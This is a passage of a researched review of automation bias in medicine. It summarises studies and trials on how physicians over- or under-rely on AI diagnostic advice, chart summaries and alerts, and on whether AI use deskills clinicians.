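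Physicians still have good reason to consider citations, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support in a source and on 66% of the others. Among the decisions where a source seemed supportive and only one side was right, CORA was right in 121 and the physician in 23. Deferring to CORA in these cases was usually the better choice, although it led physicians to replace 15 correct answers with wrong ones.

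The physicians' scepticism about unsupported answers looks less impressive by the same count. Among those decisions, only CORA was right in 50 and only the physician was right in 25. Physicians mostly kept their own answers, which preserved 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections.

These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't control which answers had good sources. They asked physicians what they thought of the sources after showing them CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to think the sources supported CORA's. An experiment that randomly paired right and wrong answers with good and bad sources would show how much the citation itself influences physicians.

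The study probably tested CORA in favourable conditions. It used only questions for which the software rated its evidence as sufficient, which were less than half of the question bank. Physicians also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Clinicians defer more when they see the AI's suggestion first, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department. Joan's doctor read that her kidneys were stable before he had formed his own view of them.

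However, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model that a clinic could host on its own computers. A version built on the stronger GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of these questions correctly. Current models are stronger still, so physicians using them would see fewer wrong answers. Nobody knows whether they would catch a larger share of those errors, which could well be harder to spot.

### The Lahore trial

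A team based at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan deliberately added errors to AI advice in a randomized trial with 44 physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint that later appeared in *NEJM AI*, describes the trial. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

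Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources, or ignore the AI. The researchers left the advice unaltered for 22 physicians and inserted serious errors into it on three of the six cases for the other 22. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

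Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, and those given error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% with error-free advice.

The average gap across all six cases understates the gap in the three with planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Even that figure includes people who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

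The control group had error-free AI, so the trial measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, not the harm of using AI. No group worked without AI, and unaided physicians could have scored above or below the 73.3% scored by the group whose AI was wrong half the time. If unaided physicians would have scored 68%, for example, even the flawed AI improved their diagnoses, whereas if they would have scored 80%, it made their diagnoses worse.

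The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong AI advice after the 20-hour course, which is reason enough not to treat a training certificate as protection. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Untrained physicians might have followed the errors more often, or just as often.

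The protocol in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is dated about three weeks before the trial began. The trial's main weaknesses are that it included only 44 people and three altered cases. Different errors, or errors that were easier to spot, could have produced a much larger or smaller effect. The same team has since run a second trial, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), to test whether well-timed prompts reduce automation bias.

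### When patients' results contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians who follow wrong advice learn from the consequences. In two online experiments, a total of 223 physicians treated a series of 60 invented patients with a made-up disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

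The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

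| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled barely sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the AI's labels when they prescribed, and still believed them after seeing 60 results. In the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5. Physicians who thought well of AI in general followed the labels no more than the others.

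Part of the problem was that the AI's label discouraged physicians from comparing treated with untreated patients, which would have exposed the error. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three to show what happened without it. Among the "barely sensitive" patients, the typical physician treated 17 and left 13 untreated. This allowed a fair comparison, and the average rating for this group was almost exactly right.

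The AI probably doesn't explain all of the error in the second experiment's ratings. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage who recovered on the drug. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered and forgotten to subtract the percentage who recovered without the drug. People make this mistake without any AI, and the experiments had no group that saw the patients without labels. The clearest measure of the AI's influence is the gap between the ratings for the two labels, which was 18.5 points in the first experiment and 20.4 in the second.

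Vinas and colleagues also consider a more charitable explanation. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These physicians might have become suspicious sooner in their own specialty, with a patient's history to consult.

But doctors in real clinics also get much worse feedback. The physicians in the experiments saw every result immediately, while a family doctor may learn months later, or never, how a patient fared. If Joan's kidneys got worse over the winter, her doctor could easily blame her diabetes and never suspect the summary.

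### Earlier evidence from images and test readings

Two studies from 2023, both older than the LLM tools now in clinics, had already found a large automation bias effect. In the first, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

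| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right after a wrong suggestion. Some of each gap reflects the benefit of right suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones, but the table doesn't show how much because it doesn't include the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions. The radiologists also went against about one in five right suggestions, so they were not simply copying.

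AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is an omission error, like the one Joan's doctor made when no drug warning appeared. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

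In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI for comparison, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

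Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, a hospital would lose accuracy overall if clinicians saw biased predictions for more than about one patient in five. The threshold for CORA was much higher, at nearly one in two, mainly because its good advice helped much more. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, based on the X-ray image. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference from 11.3 could be due to chance.

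*Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in the treatment of infections, cites a study of real patients whose heart tracings had been misread by software as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. They evidently corrected most of the errors, even in ordinary work. But heart tracings are fairly easy to check, since the whole record is on one page and many doctors can read it themselves.

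Wrong advice from people can also mislead clinicians, so these findings don't prove that clinicians trust machines more than they trust people. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether it came from an AI or a human expert. A junior doctor who accepts a consultant's mistaken opinion may be doing much the same thing as one who follows wrong AI advice. But one software product can give the same wrong advice in thousands of clinics.

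### Do clinicians with AI do better than either alone?

A clinician with AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone, as would happen if clinicians accepted all the good advice and rejected all the bad. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but no better than AI alone. CORA fits the pattern, with 70.8% for the physicians alone, 82.6% for the physicians with CORA, and 87.5% for CORA alone.

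*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and disputes the more pessimistic reading of this result. It found that most of the studies gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable, so people might do better with practice and feedback. The experiments on Lyndsay syndrome are a reason not to expect too much from this, because the physicians there got feedback after every patient. But that feedback was noisy. It showed whether a patient had recovered, and physicians had to work out for themselves that the AI was wrong. Doctors might do better if their clinic told them directly which advice had turned out to be mistaken.

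We can learn almost nothing about this question by pooling only the studies of clinicians who use LLMs. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025, but only two could be combined to estimate accuracy. Accuracy with AI was estimated at 1.59 times the accuracy without it, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a severe loss of accuracy and an impossibly large improvement. Two other studies that used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment gave an average gain of 4.9 points, but the likely range for a new study ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

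One trial found that physicians did not measurably improve when they had access to an AI that scored far higher than they did. Sánchez reports that the trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why access didn't help more, but physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement when physicians received case information in stages.

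Breast screening provides the best evidence that AI can help clinicians do better in practice, even if they sometimes trust it too much. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. If AI had made radiologists careless, more cancers would have appeared between screening rounds. Slightly fewer appeared with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without), though that difference could be due to chance.

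This result is compatible with the eye-tracking study. Suppose the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. At the rates in that study, radiologists would find about four of those ten with AI and seven without it, a loss of three. They would still find more cancers overall if the AI's prompts helped them find four more of the other 90. Over-reliance can therefore lead radiologists to miss cancers when the AI fails, but too rarely to cancel the benefit. The women whose cancers are missed because of it are still harmed, and they are not necessarily the women whose cancers would have been missed without AI.

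### From planted errors to real visits

The main experiments differ in how often the advice was wrong and in what the researchers compared it with:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5%, the software's own errors | The physicians' first answers |
| Lahore trial | 50%, planted | Right advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, planted | Right advice |
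| Jabbour and colleagues | 50%, from a biased model | No advice, and a standard model |

Researchers plant many errors to have enough to study. At realistic rates, a trial with six cases per physician might contain none. But the overall loss of accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong, so a high error rate inflates it. The 14-point loss in the Lahore trial therefore can't be used to estimate the loss in a clinic where one recommendation in 50 is wrong.

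The share of wrong advice that clinicians accept is more likely to hold in other settings. Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time, and doctors who would otherwise have been right follow its wrong advice as often as the physicians in the CORA study did. The tool would then turn about 0.7% of their decisions from right to wrong. For a doctor who makes 50 decisions a day with the tool, that is roughly one every three days. Most of these errors would be harmless, and the doctor would probably not notice any of them.

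The acceptance rate itself could be higher or lower in practice, though. It could be higher because study participants know they are being studied and may become suspicious after seeing several obvious errors in an hour, while a doctor whose software has been right for weeks may relax. But doctors in practice can also examine the patient and ask a colleague, and their mistakes can harm someone, which could make the rate lower.

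Small samples make the estimates even rougher. The retention rate in the CORA study comes from 48 decisions, and the mammography results come from 27 radiologists split into three groups. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, because wrong advice lowered accuracy in all of these studies, across different countries, specialties and kinds of software.

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covered 4,609 studies of medical LLMs and found just 19 real-world randomized trials. Only 1,048 of the studies used data from real patients, while the rest used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions.

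The closest figure on reliance in outpatient visits comes from Penda Health's clinics in 2024, where clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful responses. Many of those responses endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made, so the figure isn't a retention rate. In the simulation with flawed message drafts, physicians missed two-thirds of the flaws, but they hadn't given a first answer to compare with. Averaging these two figures with the third of right answers lost in the CORA study and the quarter of wrong heart readings accepted would not give a meaningful rate, because each measures something different.

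Clinics could measure reliance on suggested diagnoses and orders fairly directly. The software would record the clinician's plan before showing its advice, and independent reviewers would later judge both for a random sample of visits. Reliance on chart summaries is harder to measure because doctors often form their first opinion from the summary, so there is no earlier opinion to compare. Researchers would have to withhold the summary from randomly chosen visits, then compare how often doctors with and without one missed something like the letter in Joan's record.

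## Why do clinicians rely on AI too much or too little?

Joan's doctor believed a wrong summary and, two weeks later, dismissed a correct alert about her kidneys. Too much trust in software can't explain both mistakes. The summary saved him work when he was short of time, while the alert arrived among a dozen others, and acting on it would have meant more work.

Researchers have proposed that people rely on AI too much because their attention is limited, checking takes effort, and whatever they see first influences them. Researchers have also proposed that confident wording and a sense that someone else shares the responsibility contribute, but there is less evidence for these two causes.

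### Attention and the effort of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how people work with automated systems and concluded that attention is central. People monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts did this as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't stop it. The review also found that automation bias involves similar lapses of attention, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Similarly, Lyell's students missed dangerous drugs even though the researchers had told them to check the drug reference.

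People over-rely on automation even when they have only one task, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that this suggests features of the task itself also contribute, such as how hard the output is to verify.

Chart summaries take a long time to verify. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and needs ten minutes to check each summary against the record. Checking them all would take three hours and twenty minutes a day, which no clinic can spare. She will check only the summaries that look odd, so she would not check one like Joan's, which looked normal.

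Clinicians may have corrected most of the misread heart tracings because tracings are quick to check. But the earlier studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the effort that checking takes. A study could test this directly by showing clinicians the same false claim with the contrary evidence either one click away or deep in a long record.

Clinicians sometimes miss an AI's mistake because they don't know enough about the subject. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German doctors training as general practitioners. One said they could notice a wrong answer only if they already knew something about the subject. For example,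 a doctor who doesn't know that metformin is unsafe below an eGFR of 30 won't catch an order for it in such a patient, however carefully they read it.

### Anchoring: the pathology experiment

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or idea you see. Rosbach and colleagues measured it in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumour cells.

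The participants first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others.

A common way to measure the influence of advice is to ask how far a person moved towards it:

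Weight given to advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimated 40%, saw the AI's estimate of 20% and settled on 30% gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all 560 assisted estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring, but giving a second opinion nearly half the weight is sensible if it is about as good as your own. The participants did get more accurate, with their average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Better evidence of bias is that they also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far.

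To count clear mistakes, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), a participant whose first estimate was on the right side of the cut-off followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the participant followed the AI from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, the AI led to slightly more new errors than corrections, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. This is possible because the measure counts only changes that cross the cut-off, so a move from 26% to 24% can count as a new error while an improvement from 80% to 60% is not counted.

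The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right. The equivalent figure for CORA is only 2% (17 of 736), even though physicians gave up a right answer about a third of the time when CORA was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues find it reassuring that an older review reported rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. But such rates depend heavily on how often the software is wrong, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

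Some of the 38 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who says 27% one day may easily say 23% two weeks later. If the AI's estimate was also wrongly below 25%, the study would count the change as automation bias. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often pathologists' estimates cross 25% on their own.

Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. They occurred in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, at an average of 27.8 points from the true percentage compared with 19.4 without it. That difference could be due to chance, because there were so few errors and their size varied so widely.

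The evidence that the countdown increased reliance in general is stronger. The AI's weight in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when participants were in a hurry, and a separate measure of reliance increased by a statistically significant amount. Rosbach and colleagues think people used the AI to save mental effort. Relying on it more may also have been reasonable, because the participants' own estimates were worse when they had to rush.

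### Confident wording and shared responsibility

An LLM can write "kidney disease stable" in the same tone whether the last test was a week ago or fourteen months ago. A colleague who wasn't sure might hesitate, which would warn the clinician.

Seven of the 17 GP trainees thought that plausible-sounding answers tempt doctors to accept them uncritically, and three recalled being at risk of this themselves. These interviews show that doctors recognise the danger, but not how much the wording matters. CORA's citations made physicians more willing to give up right answers, but this could be due to the apparent support they offered for a claim as well as their confident style. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to present the same wrong advice in confident and hesitant versions.

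It is even harder to test whether clinicians check less because they feel the software shares the responsibility. They don't describe the responsibility as shared. Fourteen of the trainees said the decision stays with the doctor. Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. All seven said AI should not replace physicians as the main decision-makers, and some cited their legal accountability.

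But a doctor can accept full responsibility for a decision and still expect another safeguard to catch a mistake. Joan's doctor knew that his EHR warns about metformin in patients with weak kidneys. When no warning appeared, he may have taken that to mean somebody or something had checked.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

As software improves, each check is less likely to find anything, so its users have less reason to keep checking. Suppose a doctor reads 20 chart summaries a day, or 1,000 in 50 working days. One tool makes a serious error in 1 summary in 5, and a better one in 1 in 200. Suppose also that she checks 90% of the first tool's summaries but only 10% of the second's, and that she finds every error in the summaries she checks:

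| Per 1,000 summaries | Wrong 1 time in 5 | Wrong 1 time in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 5 |
| Summaries checked (assumed) | 900 | 100 |
| Errors found | 180 | 0.5 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4.5 |
| Checks per error found | 5 | 200 |

She misses 10% of the first tool's errors and 90% of the second's. The second tool is still safer, because missed errors fall from 20 to 4.5. But that is only about four times fewer, even though the second tool makes 40 times fewer errors. If its errors were on average five times as harmful as the first tool's, it would do more damage.

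Her experience would also mislead her about how often the second tool makes errors. She finds one in every 2,000 summaries, or about one every 100 working days, but there are actually ten. She never hears about the other nine, or hears about them too late to connect them with the summaries.

If each check takes two minutes, finding an error takes ten minutes of checking with the first tool and nearly seven hours with the second. A doctor with a full waiting room can probably help her patients more by spending those hours on something else, so it would be unfair to call her lazy for skipping the checks.

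The two error rates determine how many errors there are and how many checks it takes to find each one. The fall in checking from 90% to 10% is an inference, and the exact percentages are invented. A fall in checking fits what Parasuraman and Manzey say about attention, but none of the clinical experiments described so far tested it. In most of them, the AI was wrong far more often than a good tool would be. A proper test would follow the same clinicians for months while they used a reliable tool with a few planted errors, and record how often they opened the source documents.

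### Experience and specialty

More experienced clinicians seem to rely on AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four groups, from under 5 years of experience to over 15. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance fell by 0.06 with each more experienced group, or 0.18 from the least to the most experienced. The least experienced group had only two participants, so the estimate for beginners is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when software contradicted it.

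Relying less on AI is an advantage only when the AI is wrong. The mammography experiment is more informative because it separated right suggestions from wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones after a wrong suggestion and slightly better after a right one. Their experience apparently helped them tell good advice from bad at least some of the time.

Confidence is harder to interpret. Pathologists who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt sure of their assisted estimates had relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that feeling reassured increases reliance, but relying on the AI could equally increase reassurance, since it is reassuring to find that a computer agrees with you. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 with the AI's help, although the AI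 was substantially wrong on about half of the images.

General practice may make over-reliance more likely. Seven of the trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed thought so, because GPs cover a broad range of problems and often work alone. One said that a hospital doctor can call a senior colleague, while a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask AI. Nine trainees used AI to check a judgement they had already formed, which should be safer than asking it first.

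The few available measurements don't show that GPs are more easily influenced than specialists. In a cancer-risk study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, GPs gave AI advice an average weight of 0.54, similar to the pathologists' figure, but the tasks and software were too different for a real comparison. A GP will usually know less than a specialist about the disease but may know more about the patient, so which of them is more easily influenced could depend on the kind of mistake the AI makes.

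### What happens as a shift goes on

Tired doctors do not necessarily rely on AI more. A 2026 trial published in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department for four weeks. One unit could use SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, but physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

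Physicians also used the software less as a shift went on. Each extra hour at work reduced the odds that a physician would open it by 28%. If a physician used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at that rate, she would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, but the number of hours worked is only a rough measure of it. The department may also have been busier late in the shift, or more patients may already have had a plan. The decline over the four weeks could have another cause, such as the novelty wearing off. Physicians still used SHAKED when they expected it to be worth the effort, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

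The tool made no measurable difference to how long patients stayed, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Because so many physicians didn't open the tool, the trial couldn't show what effect its advice would have had if they had read it.

This result seems to conflict with the pathology experiment, where time pressure increased reliance. Research outside medicine is also mixed, with some studies finding that time pressure makes people rely on automation more and others that it makes them rely on it less. One possible explanation is that busy people do whatever takes the least effort. The pathologists already had the AI's number in front of them, so ignoring it meant more work, while the emergency physicians could save work by not opening a separate tool.

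If that explanation is right, the design of a clinic's software would determine whether its doctors rely on AI too much or too little late in the day. They would accept a summary that opens automatically with the chart, but they wouldn't use an assistant they have to open and ask for advice. Nobody appears to have tested this by offering the same advice both ways at different times of the working day.

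### Why clinicians reject good advice

Apart from alert fatigue, clinicians often rely on AI too little because it fits poorly into the clinic's routine. Some of the Boston doctors, for instance, hadn't read AMIE's emailed output before the visit. In *Implementation science-guided rollout of a standalone radiology clinical decision support system*, a hospital gave emergency physicians a separate tool to help them decide when a patient needs a spine X-ray. In a survey afterwards, only about 11 of 23 appeared to have adopted it.

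Some doctors think the advice is meant for other clinicians. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, a researcher acted as an automated system and gave emergency physicians lists of possible diagnoses while they assessed new patients. The physicians were hesitant, partly because the lists weren't adapted to triage, the quick first assessment of how urgently a patient needs care. They also tended not to think that they themselves would benefit.

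One of the hospital physicians in Germany felt much the same about the antibiotic tool, telling Grosser and colleagues that no AI could match a doctor's experience, so disagreeing with it would not make them doubt themselves. Another physician said that a disagreement would make them uncertain and would definitely have an influence. With the same tool, the first physician would be more likely to reject good advice, and the second would be more likely to accept bad advice.

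Rosbach and colleagues also had the impression that their pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the AI was right. This is compatible with the anchoring the team measured, because a pathologist can lower an estimate from 40% to 32% in response to the AI and still refuse to move it past the threshold that would change the diagnosis or the next test.

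The interviews suggest that bad advice from AI doesn't put people off for long. Most of the GP trainees had caught AI making things up, including contradictions and invented references, yet 15 of the 17 used it at least several times a week. They handled this by comparing answers with guidelines, opening the cited sources or asking again. Trainees who had given up on AI may have been less willing to be interviewed about it, so this group could be unusually forgiving.

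Finally, the clinician may know something that isn't in the record, which may be why some of the Kenyan officers didn't follow red alerts. If Joan had told her doctor that a kidney specialist had taken blood the day before, he would have been right to close the flag, but a hospital audit would have counted it as an ignored warning. Counting dismissed alerts therefore overstates under-reliance unless someone finds out why clinicians dismissed them.

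### Do clinicians lose skill?

Clinicians who rely on AI for long enough might become worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, during which AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for routine use. Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% after.

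A drop of six percentage points would matter, because finding and removing adenomas prevents cancer. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The patients, the reasons for their examinations or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs further testing.

A larger Norwegian trial has since found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

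| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's performance between the period before the AI was introduced and the period after it was removed.

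This weakens the case for deskilling but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had no chance to become dependent on it. For the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, since the last phase came on average 17 months after the first. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

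The two studies also counted different things. In an Italian-led trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from detecting adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors stop looking as carefully for the smallest growths, a measure that only counts those of at least 5 mm could miss most of the change. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review published a month after the Norwegian trial, still concludes that emerging evidence points to some loss of skill.

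Even if the Polish result is right, a clinic that always uses the AI might still find more adenomas overall. In two randomized trials, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. The loss of skill would hurt patients mainly when the software was unavailable, or when it missed a growth that an alert doctor would once have spotted.

### From colonoscopies to charts

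Reading a chart takes different skills from spotting growths on a colonoscopy video. A doctor has to decide which documents to open, notice that two facts are related, and suspect something that nobody has written down. To choose tests, the doctor also has to know how likely each disease is and what a result would change. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether these abilities fade, or how quickly.

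Clinics already record a simple measure of how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI, which they can use to check whether doctors' skills have declined. Chart review has no similar measure, so a doctor who had become worse at it would probably not know, and neither would the clinic.

Losing chart-reading skill may be more serious than losing colonoscopy skill. Colonoscopy software analyzes the same video the doctor watches, but a summary tool may draw on less of the record than the doctor can see, as happened with Joan's scanned letter. Her doctor needed to be able to search the chart himself even though the software was working normally.

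Trainees may be at greater risk than their teachers. Several of the interviewed physicians and GP trainees worried about this, and one hospital physician imagined colleagues who "stop reasoning for themselves". These are fears about the future, and no one has measured the effect in general practice. The Norwegian results are only partly reassuring, because even the less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had learned the basic skill before they used the AI. A new doctor who has read an AI summary before every visit since medical school may never have learned to prepare without one.

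A clinic could look for both problems before it introduces summaries. It could ask its doctors to prepare for a few visits from the full chart, with a time limit, and have a colleague count the important facts they missed. It could repeat the exercise a year later and compare the results with those of a clinic that hadn't yet introduced them.

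## What makes clinicians better at catching AI errors?

Joan's doctor could have caught the mistake by opening one scanned letter, but he had no reason to choose that letter over the other documents in her record. Some remedies for automation bias direct clinicians to the advice most likely to be wrong. Others get clinicians to think before they see the advice, make checking quicker, or measure how often they miss errors.

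A remedy can also do harm by making clinicians distrust good advice. Physicians in the CORA study got more answers wrong by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice, so a warning that made them more suspicious of all advice could have lowered their accuracy. A good test of a remedy therefore includes both correct and incorrect advice and reports the results for each separately, which few tests so far have done.

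### Accuracy cues

The second Lahore trial tested whether a traffic-light rating helps physicians notice bad advice. Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians, all trained to use LLMs, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. A control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light rating of the advice on each case.

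According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software averages the ratings to set the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 55% would average 80% and turn the light red.

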